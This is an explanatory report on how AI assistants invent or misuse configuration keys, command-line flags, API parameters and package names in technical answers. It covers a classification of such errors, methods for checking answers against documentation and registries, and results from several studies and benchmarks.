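# Invented configuration keys, command-line flags and API parameters in AI technical support answers

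## What counts as an invented setting?

An invented setting is a configuration key, command-line flag or API parameter that an AI assistant recommends even though no version of the software has ever had it. People who run servers, databases and cloud services often ask AI assistants technical questions, and the answers usually include exact names to type into a file or terminal. An invented name can look right because it follows the software's naming conventions and seems to describe what the user wanted. Depending on the program, using it produces an error message or has no effect.

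An assistant may give a setting name that an older release accepted, or one that belongs to a different product. These mistakes look much like invented settings, so counting inventions requires a definition that distinguishes them.

### Keys, flags and parameters

In this report, a "setting" is a configuration key, a command-line flag or an API parameter. A configuration key is a named entry in a file that a program reads, usually when it starts. In nginx, a widely used web server, the line `ssl_certificate www.example.com.crt;` gives the location of the certificate that proves a website's identity to browsers. nginx's developers call their keys "directives".

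A command-line flag is a word or letter, usually with one or two hyphens in front, that changes what a command does. With the `-V` flag, `nginx` prints details of the installed copy, such as its version and the features it supports, instead of starting a server.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another, and a parameter is a named input to such a call. For example, in Microsoft's Azure storage library, the call `delete_blobs`, which deletes stored files, takes an optional parameter `delete_snapshots` (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*). In structured data, programmers more often call such a name a field.

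Many settings work only in one particular place. Docker Compose starts groups of containers, which are isolated packages of software. Docker's *Compose Deploy Specification* gives an example that nests the key `memory` under `limits`, under `resources`, under `deploy`. A Compose file is a manifest, a file that declares what a system should run or install. Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines, also uses manifests. Users usually write them in YAML, an indented text format, and a command-line tool sends the contents to the Kubernetes API as JSON, a common data format. The same name can therefore be both a key in a file and a field in an API request.

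A schema is a machine-readable list of the settings that a program accepts, with their types and nesting. One common format is JSON Schema, which *JSON Schema* (Wright and Andrews, 2026) defines as a way to describe what a JSON document must look like. A computer can check a file against a schema line by line. nginx's reference pages are written for people instead, and have a short entry for each directive that gives its syntax, its default value and the blocks where it can appear.

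### How a setting gets into an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next token is, given the question and the text so far, and selects one. It can consult documentation or run the program only if someone has connected it to a tool, such as a terminal or a web search, or put the documentation in its input. Otherwise, it produces real and invented setting names by the same process.

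Documentation makes a large difference to how often a model writes valid API calls. Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, a small code model, 622 programming tasks that each required one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. Without documentation, the model wrote a valid call for 42% of them. When the researchers added the name of the right call and a list of its required and optional parameters, it did so for 87%.

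### One question, six wrong answers

Suppose a user asks how to turn on HTTPS and HTTP/2 for a website in nginx. HTTPS is the encrypted form of web traffic, and HTTP/2 is a newer version of the protocol that carries it. The guide that NGINX publishes (the company capitalises the name) supplies most of the right answer, and a directive from 2023 completes it:

```
server {
    listen              443 ssl;
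    http2               on;
    server_name         shop.example;
    ssl_certificate     /etc/nginx/shop.crt;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/nginx/shop.key;
}
```

The wrong answers that follow are constructed examples, not transcripts.

An assistant could invent the line `ssl_enable on;`, which has the prefix nginx uses for encryption settings and the on/off form of many real directives. In September 2024, nginx's reference page for HTTPS, *Module ngx_http_ssl_module*, listed 29 directives, and `ssl_enable` was not one of them. This is good evidence that the setting is invented, but not proof, because the directive could exist in another nginx module or one written by outside developers, and the definition also covers every past version. Showing that a setting is invented therefore takes a wider search than showing that it is real.

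The shorter line `ssl on;` was for years a working way to turn on HTTPS. nginx's developers declared it obsolete in version 1.15.0 and removed it in version 1.25.1. That release, announced in Dounin (2023), *nginx-1.25.1*, also introduced the directive `http2 on;` and deprecated the older form, `listen 443 ssl http2;`. Deprecation means that developers discourage a setting while the program still accepts it, so the older form was not yet a wrong answer for version 1.25.1. On version 1.25.0, `http2 on;` fails because the directive did not exist yet. An outdated setting here means one that exists in another version, older or newer, but not in the one in use.

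A misplaced setting is real but used in the wrong block, command or product. For example, an assistant might put `ssl_certificate` inside a `location` block, the part of an nginx file that applies to particular addresses within a site. According to the nginx reference page, `ssl_certificate` is valid only at the `http` level, which covers all sites, or the `server` level, which covers one.

Settings borrowed from a similar product are harder to classify. In the web server Apache, the line `Protocols h2` turns on HTTP/2. If an assistant offers that line for nginx, it fits the definition of an invented setting, because nginx never had it, and of a misplaced one, because it is real in another product. It makes more sense to count the line as misplaced, because the name has a traceable origin and the user can look for nginx's equivalent. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) makes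 a similar distinction in its benchmark of impossible programming requests, where a JavaScript library requested in Python falls into a different group from a package that nobody ever published. A study that only looks names up in a list cannot tell borrowed settings from invented ones, so its count of nonexistent names will include both.

Sometimes a setting's name and location are right but its value is wrong. For example, nginx accepts `ssl_protocols TLSv1.3;` but not `ssl_protocols TLS1.3;`, which is missing the "v". The unit can also be wrong. In nginx, `ssl_session_timeout 10m;` means ten minutes, but PostgreSQL, a database system, abbreviates minutes as `min`, so a user who copies `10m` into a real PostgreSQL setting gives it an invalid value.

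The last kind of wrong answer uses a real setting with a valid value, but the setting doesn't do what the user needs. In nginx, the directive `proxy_ssl_protocols` exists and accepts `TLSv1.3`, but it governs the connection between nginx and the servers behind it, so it does nothing to encrypt visitors' traffic. In Docker Compose, a user who wants to stop a container from taking more than 50 megabytes of memory needs `limits`, because `reservations` guarantees the container at least that amount and sets no maximum.

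Some failures have nothing to do with the choice of setting. A site's certificate often needs an intermediate certificate in the same file, and if the user joins the two in the wrong order, nginx fails to start and reports a key mismatch, even though every line of the configuration may be correct. An answer can also be incomplete. For example, the directive `ssl_ocsp on;`, which checks whether a visitor's certificate is still valid, works only with `ssl_verify_client`.

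### What a check for existence can catch

These classes call for different repairs. The simplest automatic test, looking the name up in the software's own reference, catches only some of them.

| Class | Example for nginx | Does a name lookup catch it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | `ssl_enable on;` | Yes | Find out whether the feature exists at all |
| Outdated | `ssl on;` | Only with a list for the user's release | Use that release's form |
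| Misplaced | `ssl_certificate` in a `location` block | No | Move the line |
| Borrowed | `Protocols h2` | Yes | Find nginx's equivalent |
| Invalid value | `ssl_protocols TLS1.3;` | No | Correct the value |
| Unsuited | `proxy_ssl_protocols TLSv1.3;` | No | Go back to what the user wanted |

The outdated line is a particular problem because nginx's reference page still lists `ssl`, with a note that it was removed. A program that only searched the page for the name would accept the line.

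The likely causes also differ. Outdated settings probably come from training text older than the user's software, and newer documentation should help with those. With borrowed settings, the model may have mixed up two products that do similar jobs. Documentation helps less with unsuited settings, because the setting is in the manual and the model has misread the task.

Researchers classify these mistakes differently, which affects what their figures count. Dasu and colleagues divide wrong code into errors and hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair it without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an error, because the method is real and the repair is small. Code that imports a module called `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the import has to be removed. By this test, `TLS1.3` is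 an error and `ssl_enable` is a hallucination. The line `ssl on;` is harder to classify, because it once worked but the user now has to replace it.

Dasu and colleagues also discuss real calls that are wrong for the purpose. They count such a call as an error if it could meet the request under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims it does something it does not. Under their definitions, an assistant that recommended `proxy_ssl_protocols` and said it encrypts visitors' traffic would have hallucinated without inventing a setting.

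Jain and colleagues use "API hallucination" even more broadly, to cover calls that do not exist, wrong uses of the right call, and real calls that are wrong for the task. Their 42% and 87% are shares of valid calls, so the remaining 58% and 13% combine all three kinds of error. They also tried a lookup that checks whether a call's name is in an index, which by design responds only to names that do not exist.

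According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), most papers on hallucination report a single error rate that combines different kinds of error. Authors also disagree about what "hallucination" means, and some reserve it for false statements that a model makes with unwarranted certainty. Defining an invented setting by whether it exists in the software avoids that dispute. Under this definition, `ssl_enable` is invented whether the assistant recommends it without qualification or warns that it may not exist. The warning matters to the user, but whether the assistant gives one is a separate measurement.

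### Which version counts

An answer should be right for the version the user runs. If the user does not name one, the question may still contain clues, such as an error message or a pasted file. In *Memory limit in version 3 compose files without using swarm*, a question on Docker's forum, the user reported that the key `mem_limit` worked in version 2 of the Compose file format, and that the documentation for version 3 had replaced it with the nested `memory` key. The user also gave the Docker version, but the right key depended on the version of the file format, which was in the first line of the pasted file.

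When nothing indicates which version the user has, the sensible standard is the current stable release on the day of the answer. Software projects already direct readers to current releases. For example, PostgreSQL's *Run-time Configuration* page for an old release has a notice that the version is unsupported, with links to the current version or another supported one. But many servers run older releases, and an answer with `http2 on;` will fail for someone who still has nginx 1.24. A good answer therefore names the version it assumes or gives both the old and new forms.

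A model may get a setting wrong because the software release came out after the model was trained, but the user's server behaves the same whatever the cause. A researcher who wants to measure what a model retained from training can reasonably use an older version as the standard, provided they name that version when they publish their figures.

A setting can be current in one version of a program and outdated in another, but an invented setting does not exist in any version at the time of the answer. A later release may add it, so any judgment that a setting is invented needs a date. Dasu and colleagues class made-up modules, compiler flags and the like as "relative" hallucinations, meaning statements that are false now but could become true. For example, if nginx had no `http2` directive in any release before June 2023, then an assistant that recommended one in 2022 was inventing it, even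 though the same line is correct today.

Even an exact version number may not be enough to tell whether a setting is valid. nginx's HTTPS module is optional and must be enabled when the program is compiled, so a copy without it lacks directives that the manual for that version describes. The value `TLSv1.3` works only if the server also has version 1.1.1 or later of OpenSSL, the encryption library nginx relies on.

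Official documentation can also be inconsistent. According to one passage in NGINX's HTTPS guide, the current default for `ssl_protocols`, which allows only TLS 1.2 and 1.3, was introduced in version 1.23.4. According to the compatibility notes further down the same page, it was introduced in version 1.27.3, and version 1.23.4 still allowed TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default. An assistant that repeated the first passage might therefore be wrong about the user's server, even though it was quoting NGINX's own documentation.

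## How can an answer be checked against the software itself?

An administrator or a program can check an answer by looking up every setting it names in the schema, help text, manual or registry that lists what the software accepts. A person can check one answer in a few minutes. Measuring how often a model invents settings requires automating the lookup for thousands of answers, and the resulting rate depends on how the program interprets abbreviations, which names it skips and what denominator it uses.

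### From an answer to a rate

The measurement has six steps.

1. Fix the product, the version and the date of the answer. Help text from the user's own machine fits the version in use, because it describes the copy that will run the command.

2. Obtain the reference source. The most reliable kind is a list that the developers publish for other programs to read. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a checker for Android code that uses the XML file in Android's development kit, which lists the methods that outside developers may call. Much other software has only text written for people, and a program that extracts names from such text can miss some. *Caruca* (2025) reports a test in which a language model turned the manuals of 120 commands into lists of options, while two graduate students spent 80 hours preparing correct lists for comparison. The model's list was perfect for 116 commands,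 but it left out three flags of `sort`, which puts lines of text in order. A checker that relied on that list would report those three flags as invented.

3. Extract every setting that the answer names, in prose as well as in code. Assistants often recommend a flag in an ordinary sentence, and a program that reads only code blocks will miss it. The opposite mistake is to count a name that the answer mentions only to warn that it does not exist.

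4. Resolve abbreviations, aliases and nesting. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gives the example of a `grep` command, which searches files for text, with the flags `-rn` and `--colour`. Here `-rn` is short for `-r` and `-n`, and `--colour` is an accepted spelling of `--color`, so a simple lookup may find neither. For a configuration key, the program has to compare the whole path, such as `deploy.resources.limits.memory` in Docker Compose. Mistakes at this step can also let inventions through. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, describe Python code that passed an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, to a real text-processing tool, `CountVectorizer`. One of their checkers missed it because the code had imported the tool under its own name, and the checker recognised only calls that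 began with the name of the library.

5. Classify each setting as valid, invalid or undetermined. A setting is undetermined if, for example, the help text is missing or two reference sources disagree. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 settings are invalid and 30 are undetermined: the true share of invalid settings is then somewhere between 4% and 7%. To separate invented settings from outdated or borrowed ones, the researcher also has to search other versions and similar products. For API parameters, a trial call to a stub, a stand-in for the real function, can replace the lookup.

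6. Divide the number of invalid settings by a stated total, and give an interval for the result.

A common choice for the interval is the 95% Wilson interval. If a share *p* of *n* settings is invalid, its limits are

```
( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )     with z = 1.96
```

If 50 of 1,000 settings in a model's answers are invalid, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is 3.8% to 6.5%. If none of 42 are invalid, the interval is 0% to 8.4%, so a short test without errors is weak evidence that a model makes none.

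The formula treats each setting as an independent trial, but a model that is unreliable on a program will get several of its flags wrong, and a checker with poor help text for a program will misclassify several of them. Researchers can account for these related errors with a bootstrap. They draw whole programs at random from their data, allowing repeats, and recompute the rate. They do this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies.

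### Which total to divide by

Suppose a model answers ten questions. One answer names ten settings, five of them invented, and the other nine answers each name one valid setting. Then 5 of the 19 settings (26%) are invented, but only 1 of the 10 answers (10%) contains an invented setting. If the model also declines ten more questions and the researcher counts those refusals as answers, the rate per answer falls to 5%.

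In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and counted how many packages (bundles of code that developers install by name) they invented. The last column of the table is the share of all answers divided by the share of questions that the model attempted.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all answers with an invention | Questions refused | Share of attempted answers with an invention |
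|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest rate per answer. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Among attempted answers, it ranks in the middle of the five models. That comparison is also imperfect, because the questions a model declines may be harder than the rest. Churilov also counts empty replies and replies of "none" as refusals, although "none" may be correct for a question that needs no code.

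The share of attempted answers with at least one invented setting is usually the most useful figure for someone who wants help, since one bad line can break a whole file. This share rises with the length of the answer. If each setting had an independent 5% chance of being invented, 14% of answers with three settings would contain at least one invention, as would 40% of answers with ten. The share of settings that are invented is therefore fairer to models that write long answers.

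Researchers can also calculate the invented share within each answer and then average those shares, so that a long list counts no more than a short one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports both this average and the overall share for eight small models whose weights anyone can download. When Qwen-1.5b recommended packages for the programming language Rust, 63.1% of all the names it gave did not exist, but the average per prompt was 39.8%. The overall share was higher because longer lists tended to contain a larger share of invented names.

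### Checking shell commands against help text

Althoubi built a flag checker for shell commands, the lines people type into a terminal, and ran the most detailed test of such a checker. The test set has 9,930 commands for 482 programs on one Linux machine. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of examples. Althoubi altered commands to make the rest, 1,986 for each of four errors: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long flag such as `--example`, and an invalid short flag such as `-x`.

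Before the command takes effect, the checker has the shell parse it without running it, looks for the program on the machine, and compares each flag with a list extracted from the program's help output and manual page. It keeps separate lists for subcommands, so a flag of `git commit` does not count as a flag of `git`. If it can extract no flags for a program, it lets the command through. Once the lists are ready, a check typically takes under three milliseconds.

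This checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false-positive rate of 10.0%. It caught all the missing programs and broken syntax, and 91.6% of each of the two kinds of invalid flag, which is the relevant figure for invented flags. The overall figure is the average of these four rates because the four errors are equally common in the test.

The first two checks raised no false alarms. The flag check raised 198, all for real flags that were missing from the extracted help text. These false alarms came from 95 programs, with at most eight from any one program. Althoubi used the bootstrap to allow for this clustering and got an interval of 7.8% to 12.2% for the false-positive rate. The Wilson formula, which ignores clustering, would give a narrower interval of 8.7% to 11.4%.

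About 30% of the false alarms involved a single hyphen followed by several characters. Such a token can be several flags combined, as in `grep -rn`, or a single flag, as in `find -name`. When the checker skipped these tokens, its false-positive rate fell to 7.0%. Its recall stayed the same, but it could not have fallen because none of the invalid flags in the test had that form. This version of the checker would miss an invented flag such as `-recursive`. Checking only long flags cut the false-positive rate to 2.3% but also cut recall to 73.5%.

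Althoubi calls the test "anti-circular", saying that independent evidence establishes which commands are invalid. That is hard to accept for flags. The test counted a flag as invalid if it was absent from a list extracted from the program's help output and manual page, and the checker looks for the flag in the same kind of list. The checker is therefore bound to catch the error when a list exists, and it misses errors when there is no list. This explains why recall for flags (91.6%) is so close to the share of programs with a usable list (91.1%). The recall figure measures how many programs have readable help text, and is weak evidence of how well the checker would recognise a flag that a program actually rejects. An independent test would run each altered command in a sealed-off environment (a sandbox) and record whether the program accepted the flag.

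The syntax and program checks are circular in the same way, since Althoubi used the same shell tools to confirm the errors and to catch them. The circularity does little harm in these checks, because the shell itself determines what it can parse and which programs it can find. Help text, by contrast, only describes a program, and the 198 false alarms show that the extracted description is often incomplete. The false-positive rate is more reliable, because people wrote the valid commands independently of the checker.

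The other weakness is that the invalid commands were made by random alteration. A model's inventions may differ, for instance by borrowing a flag from a related program. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so this test could not show how many real inventions the checker would catch.

Checkers have done worse on errors that models actually made. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran automatic checkers on Python code from six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The checkers caught between 14% and 85% of errors in using code libraries, depending on the checker, the model and the set of tasks. They also examined 600 such errors by hand, 200 from each of three task sets. On the set with the best results, two standard checkers together flagged 56.7% of the errors, but only 37.6% for the right reason. The researchers judged that an ideal checker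 of this type could catch at most 77% of the errors on that set and 48.5% on the hardest one.

These figures do not carry over directly to shell commands. They include mistakes such as passing the wrong type of data, and in Python a value's type may become clear only when the program runs. Checking a flag against a list of valid ones is easier. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a recall of over 90% on altered commands would hold for a model's own inventions.

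### How many alarms are right?

In Althoubi's test, 80% of the commands were invalid, so almost every alarm was correct. An assistant's answers contain far fewer invalid flags, so most of the flags the checker examines are valid and could trigger a false alarm.

Suppose an assistant recommends 1,000 flags and 5% of them are invalid. With a recall of 91.6%, the checker catches about 46 of the 50 invalid flags. With a false-positive rate of 7%, it also flags about 66 of the 950 valid ones. Of the 112 alarms, only 41% are right. In general, if a share *b* of flags is invalid, recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

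```
r·b / ( r·b + f·(1−b) )
```

| Share of flags that are invalid | Alarms that are right | Flags that pass but are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 27% |
| 20% | 77% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the share of invalid flags among those that pass. At a base rate of 5%, a pass lowers the chance that a flag is invalid to about 0.5%, if the recall figure holds for flags that AI systems actually invent. An alarm is only a reason to look the flag up by hand.

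Althoubi's 7% is a share of commands, but the example applies it to individual flags. A command can contain several flags, so the rate per flag is probably lower. If it were 3.5%, 58% of the alarms would be right.

False alarms also distort measured rates. In the example, the checker flags 11.2% of all flags, which is more than twice the true share of 5%. If a researcher knows the checker's error rates, the true share can be recovered:

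```
true share = ( share flagged − f ) / ( r − f ) = ( 0.112 − 0.07 ) / ( 0.916 − 0.07 ) ≈ 5%
```

The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate, though. If the rate on a particular model's answers were 9% and the researcher assumed 7%, the formula would give an invention rate of 7.2% instead of 5%. It is safer to have a person check every alarm against the program itself, which here means checking 112 flags instead of 1,000. This removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are the few inventions that the checker missed.

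### Package names as the best case

This procedure works better for package names than for flags or configuration keys, although package names are not settings. The public registries PyPI and npm hold the full lists of available Python and JavaScript packages, so nobody has to reconstruct those lists from help text. Packages are also the subject of the only comparison in which researchers put the same questions to models from two generations.

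*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) checked the package names that 16 models gave in Python and JavaScript tasks against registry lists from January 2024. The study collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not on the lists. The average share of unlisted names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

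Results depend heavily on the method, even with such a good reference source. For Python, Spracklen and colleagues measured rates of 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found 24.2% and 22.2% for the same two models.

Of 76,489 distinct invented Python package names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, and under 1% came from eight other registries. Only 0.17% were packages that had been deleted from PyPI, and about one in eight names was within two characters of a real Python package. Outdated and borrowed names therefore explain only a small part of the problem, at least for package names.

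The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times to see whether the name would recur. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. Asking each question once can estimate the average rate of invention, but it does not show whether a user who asked again would get the same wrong name.

Churilov put the same prompts to the five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the November 2026 version of the study, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were inventions. Earlier versions reported 4.6% to 6.1% for the same answers. The later figures are lower because Churilov changed the method for checking names.

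The earlier versions used fixed package lists that were older than the answers. For the new version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. If a package existed, Churilov checked its creation date and counted the name as invented only if the package was created after the answer.

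Churilov also corrected an error in the earlier versions, which had treated import names as package names and so counted correct code as invented. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, `import yaml` loads the package PyYAML.

Together with some smaller corrections, these changes lowered each model's rate by 18% to 24%. Across the five models, they removed 1,592 of 7,955 supposed inventions. Of those removed, 906 were correct import names and 299 were packages that already existed, so resolving aliases removed about three times as many as replacing the old lists. Another 305 were names that no registry would accept, such as names containing a space. Leaving these out of a security study makes sense because no attacker can register them, but a user who tried to install one would still get an error. Keeping them in the count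 would make the overall reduction 16% instead of 20%.

Modules that come with the programming language can cause a similar error, because they do not appear in the registry. When Djire and colleagues counted Python's built-in modules as inventions, the invention rate for their eight small models rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov found no built-in modules among the names flagged as invented, so the size of this error depends on how a study collects its names.

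Studies also differ on the date by which a package must be registered to count as real. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Churilov uses the day of the answer, which is the date that matters to a user.

Over two years, the best models improved on JavaScript but got worse on Python. The JavaScript rate was 4.00% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and is 2.04% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the Python rate went from 3.59% to 4.38%. With both languages combined, the rates are close, at 3.76% for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Churilov compares the 3.63% with the lowest 2024 figure, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but that figure covers only Python.

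Some of that difference may come from how the two studies collected names. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model to list the packages that its code needed or that would help with the task. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python names came from install commands it wrote unprompted. Spracklen and colleagues did not take names from import statements, because those identify modules, not packages. Churilov took names from both install commands and import statements. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data, which would make those models' rates look better.

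The change for open models is much larger. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the 2026 test, had a rate of 4.8%, while the open models of 2024 averaged 21.7%. The drop reflects which models the researchers chose as well as progress. The 2024 group included many small models, and small open models still had rates between 16% and 48% in the 2026 study by Djire and colleagues, although that study used different prompts.

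Asking a second assistant cannot replace checking the package registry, because different models can invent the same package name. Churilov found 104 names that all five models tested had invented.

### What a check for existence cannot show

A lookup only confirms that a setting exists, so it would accept nginx's `proxy_ssl_protocols` in an answer about visitors' traffic, even though that is the wrong setting for the task. Althoubi proposes using the checker as a gate in front of AI agents, but says explicitly that it does not test whether a command will have the right effect.

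Even code that runs without an error can give the wrong result. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that 76.8% of GPT-4's answers ran but only 47.7% passed the tests for a correct result, so almost three in ten ran and still failed. Unclear tasks or faulty tests caused a few of those failures, but the researchers found such problems in only about 3% of this set.

Djire and colleagues tried to measure whether recommended packages were useful, separately from whether they existed. For each task, they picked the ten real packages whose descriptions were closest to that of the package behind the task. On average, only about 15% of the names the models recommended were among those ten. The measure is rough, since a suitable package can have a very different description. But counting only nonexistent names would not show whether a model had lowered its rate of inventions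 by recommending fewer packages or safe, irrelevant ones.

A name can also exist because an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues warn in a later article (*Package Hallucinations*, 2025) that someone could publish harmful code under a name that models often invent, which would then pass any registry check. This is still uncommon. Churilov found that, within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the five newer models had invented, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

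## How often do assistants invent command-line flags?

Nobody has published a reliable rate of invented flags in AI answers. Most tests of how well models write shell commands score the whole command, which can be wrong without containing an invented flag, so their scores set only an upper limit on the rate. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scores and reports flags separately from the rest of the command.

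### Testing commands for 1,642 tools

Kali Linux is a version of Linux for security professionals, with more than 2,000 packages of command-line tools. Many are obscure, but Li and colleagues also drew on general utilities such as `git`, which tracks versions of files, and `dos2unix`, which converts line endings. The test set has 5,000 requests in plain English, about three for each of 1,642 tools, and each request calls for one command.

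Li and colleagues ran the test in three conditions. Models received the request alone, with 20 candidate tool names that included the right one, or with those names and the tools' documentation. The instructions told the models not to invent flags.

The scoring allows for aliases. Suppose the request is to search `notes.txt` for the word "error", ignoring case and showing line numbers. One right answer is `grep --ignore-case --line-number error notes.txt`. The short forms `-i` and `-n` mean the same, so an answer that uses them gets full marks. For flags, the score is

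```
F1 = 2 × flags matched / ( flags in the answer + flags needed )
```

These constructed answers show how it works:

| Answer | Flag F1 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -i -n error notes.txt` | 100% | Nothing |
| `grep -i error notes.txt` | 67% | It leaves out `-n` |
| `grep -i --show-lines error notes.txt` | 50% | `--show-lines` does not exist |
| `grep -i -c error notes.txt` | 50% | `-c` is real, but it counts the matching lines |

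An invented flag lowers the F1 score as much as a real but unsuitable one, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model invents flags. The score is 100% if a request needs no flags and the answer has none.

Li and colleagues also score positional arguments, which are values, such as file names, that the command takes in a fixed order. An answer counts as exact only if the tool, the flags and the positional arguments are all correct.

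### Documentation helps far more than the tool's name

The open-weight rows in this table are averages over 24 configurations of models that anyone can download. The other rows cover only the requests that each system answered. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.5 in this test.

| Model and information given | Right tool | Flag F1 | Positional F1 | Exact command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight average, request alone | 72.0% | 45.1% | 61.1% | 22.3% |
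| Open-weight average, with tool names | 95.2% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 28.3% |
| Open-weight average, with documentation | 94.6% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, request alone | 92.5% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, request alone | 90.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% | 59.9% |
| Codex, request alone | 91.3% | 82.4% | 63.5% | 55.8% |

When given a list of tool names, the open-weight models almost always chose the right tool, but their flag score rose by less than four points. Documentation raised it by another 39 points. Most of these models could identify the right tool but did not know its flags. Three of the 24 configurations are models that Li and colleagues trained on KaliBench data, and leaving them out lowers the first two flag averages by about one point.

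Documentation can also make up for a large difference in model size. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got 80.9% of commands exactly right when it had the documentation and could reason before answering, while GPT-5.6-Sol got 61.8% with only the request.

The documentation condition is easier than real support work in one respect, because the correct commands came from the same documentation the models received. Li and colleagues also reviewed the requests their strongest model failed in this condition and found that some of the supposedly correct commands were wrong. Removing those cases may have raised the scores slightly. However, they cut long manuals to fit an input limit, so a model may sometimes have lacked the passage it needed.

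An answer with an invented flag cannot be exact, so the share of answers with invented flags can be no higher than the share of inexact answers. For open-weight models, this upper limit is 72% with tool names and 27% with documentation. It is 38% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 40% for Claude Opus 5. The true shares could be much lower, because inexact answers also include those with missing flags, wrong file names or unsuitable tools.

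Refusals affect these scores, as they did for package names. GPT-5.6-Sol answered all but 12 of the 5,000 requests, while Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675. If unanswered requests count as failures, their exact scores are 61.7% and 44.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the missing answers to the providers' safety restrictions on security topics, which would rarely affect a question about a web server. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since the test.

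The flag scores of the three commercial systems may not be comparable with the open-weight averages. All three systems did better on flags than on positional arguments. Among the 72 open-weight results (24 configurations in three conditions), only GLM-5.2 with the request alone shows that pattern. When GLM-5.2 was also given the tool names, its flag score fell by 3.4 points and its positional score rose by 27.5 points. No other model changed in this way. The models may differ, but a change in how the researchers processed the answers could also produce such a pattern.

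Real users write less carefully than the people who design benchmarks. Li and colleagues rewrote the requests with grammatical errors, missing words and wrong word choices, and tested eight model configurations on them. The average of the tool, flag and positional scores fell by 3.2 points when the models were given only the request, and by 1.1 points when they were also given documentation. Conversational wording alone lowered the average by about half a point or less.

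### What the invented flags look like

Li and colleagues describe several recurring mistakes with flags. They do not count them.

- **Invented long forms.** Some tools have only short flags, such as `-o`. Models add a long form, as if every short flag had one.
- **Mixed long and short forms.** A tool may accept `--domain` and `-d`, and a model combines the two styles into something invalid. The same mistake appeared in the benchmark's own drafts, where a command for the emulator QEMU had `--g` instead of `-g`.
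- **Singular and plural.** A model writes `--symlink` where the flag is `--symlinks`.
- **Values turned into flags.** The tool expects a plain value in a certain position, and the model puts hyphens in front of it. In a related case, a model that Li and colleagues had trained wrote `-list-formats` where the tool expects the flag `-list` followed by the value `formats`.

Most of these flags are close to something real. Some may work, because many Linux programs accept a shortened long flag if it matches the start of only one flag. A program with `--symlinks` may therefore accept `--symlink` too, but a scorer that compares names would still mark `--symlink` wrong.

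Other inexact commands contain no invented flag. Li and colleagues found harmless examples when they reviewed the benchmark's drafts by hand. One request was to run `git` with a particular working directory, which needs `-C`. The draft instead used the work-tree option, a real flag that changes something else. A `dos2unix` command had the right flag but the input and output files in the wrong order. A third draft, for `kustomize`, left out the word `bash`, although the request had named that shell.

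The appendices contain no separate count of invented flags in the models' answers. Li and colleagues wrote a program that runs a command and looks for error messages about unknown options, but they used it to clean the benchmark. Running it on the models' answers would give roughly the rate of invented flags.

### Inventing flags with the manual at hand

The clearest evidence that models invent flags comes from how the benchmark was made. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max the documentation for each of 2,372 tools and asked it to write 10 to 13 requests with matching commands, using only documented flags. When they first inspected the commands by hand, over half had invented or misspelled options, such as `--silent` for a tool whose flag is `--silence`.

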